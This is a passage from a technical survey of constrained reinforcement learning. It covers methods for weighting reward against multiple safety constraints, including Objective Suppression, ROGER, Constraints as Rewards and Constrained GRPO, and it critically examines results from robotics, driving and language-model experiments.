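The extra gradients added little computation. On tasks with three to five gradients, computing them took 1% to 2% of each update, and solving the small optimisation problem took at most 0.14%. Calculations with the Fisher matrix took 13% to 18%. CoMOGA took 17.5 hours to train on one goal task, compared with 16.8 hours for CAPQL and 24.1 hours for LP3. With dozens of limits or a much larger network, storing and comparing the gradients could add substantial overhead.

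Accuracy is a harder problem, because noise changes the angles between gradients. Suppose two true gradients are exactly opposite, and each estimate has an independent error whose squared length is nine times that of the true gradient. The measured cosine similarity will then be around −0.1 instead of −1. A projection rule would remove very little, and a solver would find a direction that seems to improve both costs but consists mostly of noise. Gu and colleagues warn that gradient manipulation may fail to converge to an optimal solution because of a related bias, which arises when the weights are computed from the same noisy gradients they multiply. They address this by making the estimates more accurate as training goes on.

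If the gradients of two costs are exactly opposed, no direction can lower both costs to first order, even with perfect estimates. Gu and colleagues' guarantee excludes an angle of 180 degrees for this reason. If both costs are over their limits in this case, CoMOGA's recovery problem has no solution and the policy does not change. An ordinary Lagrangian method would keep changing the policy unless its penalties balanced. It would lower one cost and raise the other. A designer may want this if the first cost measures collisions and the second measures slow driving.

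Progress slows well before that point. If two costs are equally far from their limits and their gradients have a cosine similarity of −0.99, the shortest step that reaches both limits is about 14 times as long as the distance to either one. Once the program shortens that step to $\delta$, each cost moves only 7% as far towards its limit as it would if a step of the same length were chosen for that cost alone.

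## Adaptive weights in driving and robot control

If an agent can't reduce two costs at once, it can at least stop pursuing reward until it is safer. GCPO does this by capping the reward's weight. Two applied methods, one for self-driving and one for walking robots, rely heavily on weakening the reward near danger. A third removes the reward and trains on constraints alone.

### Turning down the reward

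Suppose the reward gradient also has a weight, $w_0$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \Big( w_0 \nabla_\theta J_r - \sum_{i} w_i \lambda_i \nabla_\theta J_{c_i} \Big).$$

Relative to the reward, the coefficient on constraint $i$ is now $w_i\lambda_i/w_0$. Halving $w_0$ therefore moves the policy in the same direction as doubling every constraint weight, but half as far. The ratio between any two constraints' coefficients stays the same, so lowering the reward weight can't correct an imbalance in which one constraint's penalty outweighs another's.

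This equivalence fails if the reward weight varies from state to state. A program can keep $w_0$ near 1 on an empty road and near zero at a crowded crossing, whereas a single multiplier gives safety the same weight relative to reward in both places. Varying the reward weight this way may produce a safer policy even if the method weights the constraints poorly against each other, so experiments need to test the reward weight and the weights between constraints separately.

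### Objective Suppression

Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* that a policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still be unsafe in rare situations. Suppose a car passes a certain junction on one trip in a thousand and crashes there half the time. These crashes add only 0.0005 collisions per trip, so the car can meet a limit of one collision per hundred trips without learning to handle the junction.

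Their Uniformly Constrained MDP (UCMDP) instead requires

$$Q_{c_i}(s,a) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every constraint } i \text{ and every reachable pair } (s,a),$$

where $Q_{c_i}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Uniformly" means that rare states have to meet the limit as well as common ones. It doesn't mean that the constraints have equal weights.

The researchers also contrast the UCMDP with limits that depend only on the state. If two cars have to negotiate a narrow corridor, such a limit could keep a car out because the corridor is risky. Under the UCMDP, the car can enter if its policy can negotiate the corridor safely. But the UCMDP's requirement is very strict for common policies. A policy that draws its steering angle from a bell curve can pick any angle, so near a wall it could always pick one that breaks the limit.

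Solving the UCMDP directly would take a multiplier for every constraint in every state and action. Objective Suppression replaces these multipliers with a formula. For each constraint, the program trains a safety critic, a network that estimates $Q_{c_i}$, and treats the estimate as the probability of harm. The policy then learns from

$$e^{-\kappa \sum_i Q_{c_i}}\, Q_r \;-\; \sum_i \big(w_i Q_{c_i}\big)\, Q_{c_i},$$

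where $Q_r$ is the expected future reward and $\kappa$ sets how strongly risk suppresses it. Each cost has a coefficient equal to a fixed weight $w_i$ times its estimated risk.

With $\kappa = 3$ and both fixed weights equal to 1, a collision risk of 0.1 and a lane-departure risk of 0.2 give the reward a weight of 0.41. If both risks rise to 0.5, the reward's weight falls to 0.05, and the collision coefficient rises from 0.25 to 10 times the reward's weight. The ratio between the two cost coefficients is $w_1 Q_{c_1}/(w_2 Q_{c_2})$, so the balance between the constraints depends only on the risk estimates and the hand-set weights, not on how strongly $\kappa$ suppresses the reward.

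Zhou and colleagues present these coefficients as approximate multipliers for the UCMDP. They appear in the gradient where the multipliers would, but their formula omits the limit $\epsilon$, which the researchers assume is small. A designer therefore can't set a collision limit and expect training to find the coefficient that meets it. The update also averages over the states the agent visits, so the rare junction still contributes very little to training.

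### Fewer collisions and less progress

The researchers combined their method with Recovery RL, in which a second policy takes over when a critic's risk estimate for an action is too high. They suppressed the objectives of both policies. In the Ant task, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. In Safe Bench, a simulated car earned reward for progress along a route and had to avoid collisions and stay in its lane. The results are averages over five seeds for Ant and three for Safe Bench.

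| Task and method | Reward | Collisions | Collapses (Ant) or lane violations (car) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, fixed reward penalty | 1,133.63 | 69.70 | 0.39 |
| Ant, Recovery RL | 1,279.62 | 6.47 | 0.42 |
| Ant, suppression with κ = 3 | 1,215.49 | 4.36 | 0.43 |
| Ant, suppression with κ = 1 | 1,175.79 | 2.93 | 0.54 |
| Safe Bench, fixed reward penalty | 159.42 | 0.55 | 63.03 |
| Safe Bench, Recovery RL | 124.80 | 0.24 | 33.35 |
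| Safe Bench, suppression | 83.17 | 0.078 | 13.04 |

On Ant, the reported 33% reduction in collisions is for $\kappa = 3$ relative to Recovery RL, and the reward fell by 5%. With $\kappa = 1$, collisions fell by 55% and the reward by 8%. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the formula, in which a larger $\kappa$ suppresses the reward more at the same risk. The difference in collisions is large compared with the variation between seeds, so it is probably not due to noise. The researchers leave the effect of $\kappa$ for further study.

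On Safe Bench, suppression cut collisions and lane violations by more than 60% each compared with Recovery RL, but it also cut reward by a third, which the researchers call a small decrease. A car that makes less progress has fewer chances to crash, so part of the improvement may come from driving less. Dividing violations by reward roughly corrects for this, and by that measure collisions fell by 51% and lane violations by 41%.

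Zhou and colleagues attribute the Ant result partly to a better balance between constraints. In plain Recovery RL, a high weight on collapsing made the recovery policy ignore obstacles, and a low weight made it collapse in front of them. Weighting each cost by its risk could help with this conflict. But the number of collapses didn't improve, and the loss of reward on Safe Bench suggests that the weaker reward also mattered. Keeping the risk-based cost coefficients and setting $\kappa$ to zero could separate the two effects, but the researchers don't report this test. They also report no results without Recovery RL and no comparison with adaptive Lagrange multipliers.

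They also tested a variant on proprietary driving data covering thousands of real-world miles. Compared with Recovery RL alone, the car travelled further, its collision rate improved by 2% and harsh braking improved by 38%. The collision improvement was far smaller than on Safe Bench. They then deployed the method on a fleet of real vehicles and say it performed as it had in simulation, but they give no figures for the fleet.

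### ROGER: weakening the reward before a limit

*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) introduces Reward-Oriented Gains via Embodied Regulation (ROGER), which adjusts the coefficients of a walking robot's reward and penalties. Robotics researchers call these coefficients gains. ROGER adjusts them according to how close the robot is to each limit, such as the furthest it may tilt, without using multipliers.

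Let $x_i$ be the estimated size of penalty $i$ divided by its threshold. The program calculates

$$\Delta = \min\Big(1, \sum_j x_j^2\Big), \qquad \mu_0 = 1 - \Delta, \qquad \mu_i = \Delta\, \frac{x_i^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

The reward is multiplied by $\mu_0$ and each penalty by its $\mu_i$, and these coefficients always sum to 1. If the robot's sideways roll is at half its threshold and its forward pitch at a fifth, the coefficients are 0.71 for the reward, 0.25 for roll and 0.04 for pitch. Doubling a penalty relative to its threshold quadruples its coefficient compared with those of the other penalties, as long as the other penalties stay the same.

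When roll is at 80% of its threshold and pitch is at 60%, the squares of these fractions sum to 1, so the reward's coefficient is zero even though the robot has reached neither limit. Four penalties at half their thresholds have the same effect. Adding constraints, or counting one twice, therefore makes ROGER more cautious even when each has plenty of slack. In a Lagrangian method, by contrast, a constraint that stays slack eventually has no influence.

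ROGER calculates separate coefficients for each time step, using data from the previous eight episodes. If the robot tends to tilt at one point in its stride, ROGER reduces the reward's weight only at that point. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong say on their conference poster that this avoids the update delay of learned coefficients. It avoids the slow build-up of a multiplier, but the estimates still depend on past episodes. They are also noisy, and Lim and Yoo (2026) warn in *LOCU* that adaptive weights correlated with the gradients can bias the update.

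### Tests on four-legged robots and a hopper

The main experiment used a simulation of the Unitree B1, a 60-kilogram four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for forward speed, and the thresholds for roll and pitch were 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The researchers tuned the competing methods by grid search and trained each for 500 episodes, with more than ten repetitions.

The Lagrangian method had an estimated violation probability of 0.02. The fixed penalty led to three violations in 25,000 time steps, CRPO to none in 25,000, and ROGER to one in 50,000. ROGER reached a speed of 0.6 metres per second, compared with about 0.3 for the fixed penalty and CRPO. The paper describes this as a 50% improvement, but by these figures the speed doubled. ROGER also matched the speed of a robot trained without penalties, which had an estimated violation probability of 0.85.

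The violation counts are too small to rank the three safest methods. At 50 time steps per episode, 25,000 steps make up only one training run, so the counts may not cover all the repetitions. The paper estimates the fixed penalty's violation probability at $2 \times 10^{-12}$ by fitting a smooth distribution to the angles. Three violations in 25,000 steps is about one in 8,000, so that estimate is far too low.

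Two results suggest that ROGER benefits mainly from the balance between reward and penalties. The researchers tested barrier penalties, which also rise sharply near a limit but leave the reward at full strength, and estimated their violation probabilities at 0.16 to 0.60. On a simulated one-legged hopper, they ran ROGER with only a torque penalty or only an orientation penalty, and each version reduced its own penalty about as much as the version with both. A single penalty leaves no relative weights between constraints to adjust, so such adjustment can't explain the reduction. A direct test would fix the penalties' relative weights and let only their total weight vary against the reward, but the main experiments don't include one.

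With both penalties, the hopper covered 6.6 metres, 20% more than with the default reward function and about as much as with CRPO. It used 57% less torque than with the default and tilted 59% less. These averages come from more than 20 training runs. The researchers set the torque threshold at the maximum value, though, so the hopper didn't need to use less torque to meet the limit. ROGER penalises torque even when it is below the threshold, which could reduce reward on a task that needs strong movements. The researchers don't guarantee that the hopper won't fall, because its dynamics violate their assumptions.

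They also trained a real 60-kilogram robot from scratch in five trials, each lasting almost an hour. The robot never fell, kept its roll and pitch within the limits and reached 0.3 metres per second after about 40 minutes. A wheeled frame with slack ropes was in place in case it fell. In further tests, the robot learned to walk on gravel, on a slippery surface and with a shifting load. On a field of steps, it failed at first and needed to start from a trotting gait. They did not run any competing method on the real robot, and five trials without a fall are statistically compatible with a fall rate as high as 45% per trial.

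### Reducing the reward that an agent collects

Another way to weaken the reward is to make unsafe behaviour earn less of it. *CaT* (2024) introduced Constraints as Terminations, which multiplies the current and all future rewards by $1-\delta$ after a violation. The robot keeps moving, but the learning algorithm treats part of its future reward as lost. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, use the rule

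$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i \min\Big(1, \frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\Big),$$

where $c_i^+$ is the current violation, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running estimate of the largest one, and $p_i$ is a cap chosen by the designer.

Only the constraint with the largest term affects $\delta$, much as in worst-first selection, so reducing a smaller violation that occurs at the same time brings no benefit. An agent can also increase its return through small violations. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99. Violating a limit at every step with $\delta = 0.001$ lowers its return by about 9%, so the violation is worthwhile if it raises the reward by more than 10%. With $\delta = 0.01$, the violation would have to double the reward. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore describe such soft constraints as strong preferences with no guarantee. For hard constraints, they set the cap to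 $p_i = 1$, so that any violation that reaches the running maximum removes all future reward.

Negative rewards cause a further problem, because scaling them down after a violation raises the total. If a step earns 1 for the task and loses 3 for power use, its total is −2, and a violation with $\delta = 0.5$ changes this to −1. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by expressing terms such as power use as non-negative rewards for using less. Objective Suppression has the same weakness when expected rewards are negative. If two actions both have a return of −10 and reward weights of 0.9 and 0.3, the safer action contributes −9 and the riskier one −3. The cost terms then have to outweigh the riskier action's advantage of 6.

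Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with an arm to reach target positions in simulated lunar conditions. Their method reduced the time spent violating soft limits by up to a factor of ten compared with an unconstrained policy, and it had no hard-limit violations. The average position error was 3.22 centimetres. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) instead starts reducing future reward before the robot reaches a limit, so that training discourages it from getting close.

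### Constraints as Rewards

Robot designers often combine several goals into one reward and tune their weights by hand. In *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues instead write every goal as a constraint and set the reward to zero. The Lagrangian becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \sum_i \lambda_i\big(d_i - J_{c_i}(\pi)\big),$$

and the multipliers take the place of the hand-tuned weights. A constraint can limit a probability or an average value, and it can apply at one chosen time step or over the whole episode.

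With no reward, the direction of the policy update depends only on the relative sizes of the multipliers $\lambda_i$, apart from the effect of a bonus for random actions in the underlying algorithm. A multiplier usually measures how much loosening its limit would increase the achievable reward. Here the reward is always zero, so multipliers of zero would be optimal once the robot meets every limit. During training, the multipliers instead reflect how persistently the robot has failed at each goal.

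The researchers tested this on Tachyon 3, a six-legged robot with wheels that has to stand up from a random pose. Twelve constraints require its hip and knee joints to end within 0.001 radians or metres of their targets. Others require it to avoid falling, keep its body off the floor, limit its joint speed and finish level. Three of these constraints require the probability of an event to be zero, which no policy can satisfy with slack. Violations can therefore raise their multipliers, but there is never any slack to lower them. Slater's condition also fails, so the zero-gap theorem doesn't apply.

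During training, the multiplier for falling plateaued early, while those for pose, floor contact and joint speed kept rising. The multiplier for finishing level rose, then fell once the robot had learned to finish level. The weights therefore responded to which constraints were still hard to satisfy.

### What replaced the hand-made reward

Ishihara and colleagues compared their method with five hand-designed rewards, using only the pose and fall constraints to make the comparison fairer. The robot trained with their method reached the target pose, but those trained on the hand-designed rewards didn't. The researchers don't claim that every reward function would fail.

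The comparison also changed more than the source of the weights. Each hand-designed reward combined all the joints into a single measure of error, whereas the constraints gave each joint its own multiplier, and the error formulas differed too. A clearer test would keep the same constraint signals and fix their multipliers, for example at the values reached at the end of training. This corresponds to a dual step size of zero, which Ramirez and colleagues identify with fixed penalties. Without that test, we can't tell whether the robot needed weights that change during training or only better fixed ones. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), an earlier study of legged robots, suggests that fixed weights can be enough. It says that suitable reward coefficients can produce similar controllers, and that the advantage of constraints is that they simplify the engineering.

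Multipliers still have settings, though these may be easier to choose. In *ECO* (2026), which limits the energy use of a walking humanoid, training converged stably with dual step sizes of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The choice of learning algorithm mattered more for Tachyon 3. PPO-Lagrangian and Constraints as Terminations both failed to learn the task. SAC-Lagrangian learned more slowly but reached a similar final performance to the researchers' own algorithm, which predicts a distribution of future returns. Learning curves for these comparisons average five seeds.

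An ablation added the constraints one type at a time. Each row averages ten runs, and a higher pose score is better.

| Constraints | Pose score | Floor contact (%) | Highest joint speed (rad/s) | Final roll / pitch (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and fall | 0.925 | 0.5 | 3.038 | 3.896 / 5.672 |
| Plus floor contact | 0.920 | 0.1 | 8.937 | 6.933 / 3.782 |
| Plus joint speed | 0.901 | 1.0 | 1.136 | 3.839 / 4.698 |
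| Plus finishing level | 0.896 | 0.6 | 1.673 | 0.057 / 0.057 |

Each new constraint improved its own measure, as the researchers say, but some made another measure worse. Limiting floor contact almost tripled the highest joint speed. Limiting joint speed then raised contact to 1.0%, twice its level before the contact constraint. With all the constraints in place, contact was still slightly higher than at the start, and the pose score had fallen by about 3%. The table gives no measure of variation, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

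The researchers transferred the policy to the real robot without further training. It stood up from all ten poses used in the simulation and from nine harder ones with extended knees. They didn't test a competing policy on the hardware. They acknowledge that constraints alone don't suit tasks such as walking as fast as possible, where the designer wants to maximise something and has no natural limit to set. They suggest combining constraints with a reward for those tasks.

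## How advantage normalisation reweights constraints in large-model training

The methods covered so far change constraint weights by design. A routine normalisation step can also change the weights unintentionally when researchers train language models or robot policies built on them.

### How GRPO scores a group of outputs

PPO needs a critic, the network that predicts future reward and cost, and for a large model the critic can be as big as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to train language models on mathematics, works without one. The program samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, or $G$ trajectories from the same starting state, and compares their rewards. Output $j$ gets the advantage

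$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards within the group, called the *spread* below. If every output earns the same reward, the program sets all the advantages to zero and the group has no effect on the model.

With several costs, the program can standardise at two different points. *Combining first* means computing $S_j = R_j - \sum_i \lambda_i C_{i,j}$ for each output and then standardising $S$. *Standardising first* means doing this to the reward and to each cost separately, and then combining the results:

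$$A_j^{\text{comb}} = \frac{S_j - \bar S}{\sigma_S}, \qquad A_j^{\text{std}} = \frac{R_j - \bar R}{\sigma_R} - \sum_i \lambda_i\, \frac{C_{i,j} - \bar C_i}{\sigma_{C_i}}.$$

Combining the reward and cost advantages before standardising them divides every term by the same number, so the coefficient on cost $i$ relative to the reward is still $\lambda_i$. Standardising each advantage separately before combining them changes this coefficient to $\lambda_i \sigma_R / \sigma_{C_i}$, where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{C_i}$ are the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages. This implicitly weights constraint $i$ by $w_i = \sigma_R/\sigma_{C_i}$.

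Suppose a driving model generates 16 plans for one scene, half of them reach the destination, and all multipliers are 1. The table gives each signal's coefficient relative to the reward.

| Signal | Spread | Combining first | Standardising first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the destination (8 of 16 plans) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaving the lane (8 of 16) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Colliding (1 of 16) | 0.24 | 1 | 2.1 |
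| Predicted contact risk, nearly equal for all plans | 0.02 | 1 | 25 |

The hidden weight grows as violations become rarer, but for a yes-or-no cost the group size limits it. A single violation among 16 plans gives the smallest nonzero spread, so the weight can't exceed 2.1 here. With 1,000 plans it could reach about 16. A cost that varies continuously has no such limit, and its weight can become very large when the outputs hardly differ.

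The ratio of the spreads changes from prompt to prompt, so the multiplier cannot absorb it as it would a fixed weight. In a scene where half the plans collide, the hidden weight on collisions would be 1 instead of 2.1, so the same multiplier would penalise a collision there about half as much. The limit, however, counts collisions in both scenes equally. This mismatch can change the policy that training settles on, as well as how fast it gets there.

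Like dividing by the gradient's norm, standardising first removes each cost's units from the policy update, but usually not from the multiplier's update.

### Why combining first can also go wrong

The argument against combining reward and cost before standardising is that the shared denominator $\sigma_S$ also changes with the multiplier $\lambda$. Suppose half the outputs take a shortcut that earns a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other half earn neither. The combined signal is $1-\lambda$ for a shortcut and 0 otherwise. After standardising, a shortcut has an advantage of +1 whether $\lambda$ is 0 or 0.99, and −1 as soon as $\lambda$ passes 1. The multiplier therefore controls only the sign of the update, which is the bang-bang behaviour described in the section on oscillation. Standardising first gives a shortcut an advantage of $1-\lambda$, which shrinks smoothly to zero as $\lambda$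 approaches 1.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the general problem with summing rewards. If the components vary in opposite directions, their variations cancel and the normalisation denominator shrinks towards zero, so dividing by it turns noise into large advantages.

A term with a tiny coefficient can also dominate. Suppose all 16 outputs in a group earn the same reward, but one breaks a limit. Combining the reward and penalty before standardising gives that output an advantage of −3.9 for any positive multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.001, standardising them separately before combining would give it −0.0039.

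Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that combining rewards before standardising them also loses information. With two outputs and two yes-or-no rewards, total scores of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 2 (−0.71 and 0.71). Their method, GDPO, standardises each reward first, so the gap between the outputs is twice as large for scores of 0 and 2 as for scores of 0 and 1. It then standardises the sum over the whole batch, so the rewards again share a denominator, but one computed over many prompts.

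Researchers could avoid both problems by subtracting the averages without dividing. Liu and colleagues tried this in five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools. The model matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to learn the required output format. The rewards had fixed weights, so the test doesn't show how this option would work with multipliers that can grow.

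*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) combines the reward and constraint terms before standardising, and sets a minimum for the denominator that grows with the average size of the returns. After standardising, it adds terms that favour trajectories within the limit. On a simulated hybrid vehicle that had to finish a trip with its battery near a target charge, the method reached 75.4% average sustained feasibility, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian. The two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to the minimum.

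### Constrained GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, introduced a Lagrangian version of GRPO and recommend standardising first. Their costs are 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so each limit is a maximum violation rate. Each constraint has an unrestricted number $z_i$, which rises during violations, and a softmax turns these numbers into multipliers:

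$$\lambda_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_r} + \sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \lambda_r = 1 - \sum_i \lambda_i.$$

Here $\lambda_r$ is the reward's coefficient. Because the coefficients sum to 1, one constraint can account for almost all of the update without making it larger. The researchers warn that if one limit is impossible to meet, progress on the others could stall.

Their argument compares how the update responds to a multiplier. Let $N_i$ be the group's estimate of the gradient of cost $i$, and $g$ the whole policy update when combining first. With the other coefficients fixed, their result can be written as

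$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \lambda_i} = -\frac{N_i}{\sigma_S} + \frac{\text{Cov}(S, C_i)}{\sigma_S^2}\, g.$$

The first term is the intended stronger push against cost $i$. The second appears because $\lambda_i$ also changes the shared denominator. If the advantages are standardised first, the derivative is just $-N_i/\sigma_{C_i}$.

Girgis and colleagues conclude that when the reward and constraints are combined before normalisation, changing one multiplier alters the relative weight of the reward and the other constraints. This can be true across a batch of prompts, but not within a single group. Within a group, the second term is a multiple of $g$, so it only changes the length of the whole update, and the softmax also preserves the ratios between the other coefficients. Across a batch, raising the collision multiplier changes the denominator in groups where collisions vary but not in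 groups without collisions, so the overall balance between reward and lane keeping may change.

The researchers also show that, if the coefficients apply to standardised costs, combining before standardising multiplies each $\lambda_i$ by $\sigma_{C_i}/\sigma_S$. Measured on the raw costs, standardising first changes the ratios. Since the limits apply to raw costs, neither order simply preserves what the designer specified. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, but defend it as more stable.

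### Tests with two and three constraints

The simplest test used a 10-by-10 grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. The limit for each violation rate was 1%. Over five seeds, standardising the advantages before combining them made learning more consistent, and the violation rates rose towards their limits as the multipliers adjusted. When the advantages were combined first, both rates dropped almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small.

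That result seems to contradict the hidden weights, since standardising first should penalise rare violations more. The shared denominator probably explains this. Once all eight episodes in a group reach the goal, only the costs vary, and combining first turns even a tiny penalty into a full-sized advantage. A test with fixed coefficients is consistent with this explanation. When combining first, a lava coefficient of 0.01 was enough to bring lava visits close to their minimum, while standardising first reduced them gradually as the coefficient rose.

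In the second test, on the driving benchmark NAVSIM-v2, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters learned to plan four seconds of driving. It was rewarded for progress, comfort and similar goals. Three constraints each had a target of 99% compliance: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The table gives results on difficult real scenes, plus the overall score on synthetic scenes where the car starts from a disturbed position. All values run from 0 to 1.

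| Method | No collision | Drivable area | Progress | Overall, real | Overall, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Combining first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Standardising first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Standardising first improved compliance but reduced progress somewhat. No method reached 99% on the drivable area in these scenes. PPO-Lagrangian avoided more collisions and had the best overall score on the synthetic scenes, but it needed a second 3-billion-parameter model as its critic. Standardising first also scored higher in GRPO with fixed weights, although no fixed-weight version beat the starting model on either set of scenes.

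In the constrained run that combined first, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum of 1 and the reward's coefficient fell almost to zero, yet compliance stayed below target and progress kept increasing for much of training. The shared denominator would produce this result in groups where every plan stays on the road, because only the reward varies there and dividing by the denominator cancels its tiny coefficient. In the constrained run that standardised first, drivable-area compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. At around step 2,500 collisions became more frequent, and the collision multiplier rose sharply while the drivable-area multiplier fell.

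In the third test, Girgis and colleagues trained language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and three constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer. Format and integer validity had to reach 99%. The table shows the share of correct answers in the evaluation, followed by the average answer length.

| Model size | Required correctness | Combining first | Standardising first | PPO-Lagrangian |
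|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0%, 247 | 71.2%, 293 | 60.4%, 347 |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1%, 335 | 80.2%, 350 | 64.2%, 753 |
| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1%, 120 | 88.7%, 257 | 89.1%, 328 |

The gap between combining first and standardising first is largest for the 7-billion-parameter model, where combining first also gave much shorter answers. A stronger model produces more groups in which every answer is correct, and in those groups combining first rewards brevity at full strength. GDPO, which standardises first but has no correctness limit, reached 76.8% at this size. The order alone therefore probably doesn't explain the 88.7%, and the multipliers seem to matter too.

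According to the paper, the models met their limits on the training problems, and small shifts explain the lower scores in the evaluation. A drop from 95% to 73.1% isn't small, so combining first either generalised badly or didn't meet the 95% limit in training. The driving and mathematics tables also omit the variation between training runs.

These experiments are still the most direct evidence on whether to standardise before or after combining, because they change only that order and keep the multipliers, limits and tasks the same. They suggest that a shared denominator did more harm than the hidden weights. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar comparison with two rewards and no limits, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy stayed at its peak when the rewards were standardised first, but peaked early and then declined when they were combined first. None of these tests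 used a continuous cost with a very small spread, where the hidden weight would be largest.

### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the method to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot arm has to handle objects without touching nearby obstacles. The model trains inside a *world model*, a network that predicts video of each movement's outcome. One network scores task success in the predicted frames, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step. The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.

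The program samples 16 trajectories per situation and standardises reward and cost separately. The SafeDojo researchers, following Girgis and colleagues, say that separate normalisation preserves the relative structure of the two signals. It preserves how the trajectories compare on each signal, but changes how much a unit of cost counts against a unit of reward. If the reward has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the contact risk has one of 0.02, a multiplier of 0.2 on the standardised signals has the same effect as a multiplier of 3 on the raw signals. The researchers also object that combining the signals before normalising relies on a fixed penalty coefficient, but an adaptive multiplier works with either order.

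On the simulated tasks used for training, SafeDojo completed 53.25% of attempts without a collision, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method. With obstacles in new positions, the two were almost equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%. On a real robot, SafeDojo had the best average over five tasks, 70%, though the researchers advise caution because they ran few trials.

In SafeDojo's ablations on one task, an adaptive multiplier starting at 0.3 gave 48% safe success, and a multiplier fixed at 0.3 gave 46%. Changing the starting value made a larger difference, with 38% safe success at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates. At the selected checkpoint, the average predicted cost was 0.101, which lowers the multiplier by only 0.005 per update, so an unsuitable starting value could persist for much of training. The ablations don't compare the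 two orders of normalisation, and because SafeDojo has only one cost, they can't show how hidden weights affect the balance between constraints.

### Multipliers for several reward models

Researchers used multipliers on language models before GRPO became common. Developers often train a language model on the combined scores of several *reward models*, networks that learn from human judgements to rate different qualities of an output. Beyond a certain point, a higher score no longer means a better output. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that this point depends on how the reward models correlate. They set a threshold for each reward model at that point and used the multipliers as changing weights to keep the score from exceeding it.

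Later work found these multipliers hard to tune. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that the original method's smooth cap, which limited multipliers to between −1 and 1, kept them high for too long after the model had met a constraint, and replaces it with a simple cut-off. *L3Ms* (2024) set minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, whose reward models are negatively correlated. It found learned multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate, and met both requirements with multipliers set by design instead.

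Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) used more constraints in *ConstrainedSQL*, where they trained language models with GRPO to turn questions into database queries. The reward is 1 if the query returns the correct result. The five constraints require that the response has the right format, the query runs, the response is long enough, the answer makes up 25% to 75% of the response, and the query makes up enough of the answer. Each constraint has its own multiplier and must be met at least 95% of the time. The constraints are fixed rules, not learned reward models.

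Chen and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples and compared their models with SQL-R1, which uses a hand-designed reward. The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the correct result. The researchers reran SQL-R1 to get its figures.

| Benchmark | SQL-R1, 3 billion | ConstrainedSQL, 3 billion | SQL-R1, 7 billion | ConstrainedSQL, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, development set | 79.3 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 85.2 |
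| Spider, test set | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 86.7 |
| BIRD, development set | 51.3 | 55.0 | 60.9 | 61.9 |

The gains at 7 billion parameters are smaller when compared with SQL-R1's originally published scores, and its BIRD score of 63.1 is higher than ConstrainedSQL's. The researchers show the reward and all five constraint rates improving and levelling off during training, but they don't plot the multipliers. They also don't test the same five signals with fixed coefficients, so the improvement could come from simpler signals instead of adaptive weights.

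The algorithm applies GRPO to the Lagrangian as a whole, which suggests that it combines the reward and constraints before normalising. If so, the group's standard deviation would be a shared denominator affecting all five constraints. When every response in a group has the right format, a query that runs and the same correctness, even a small multiplier on response length could produce full-sized advantages.
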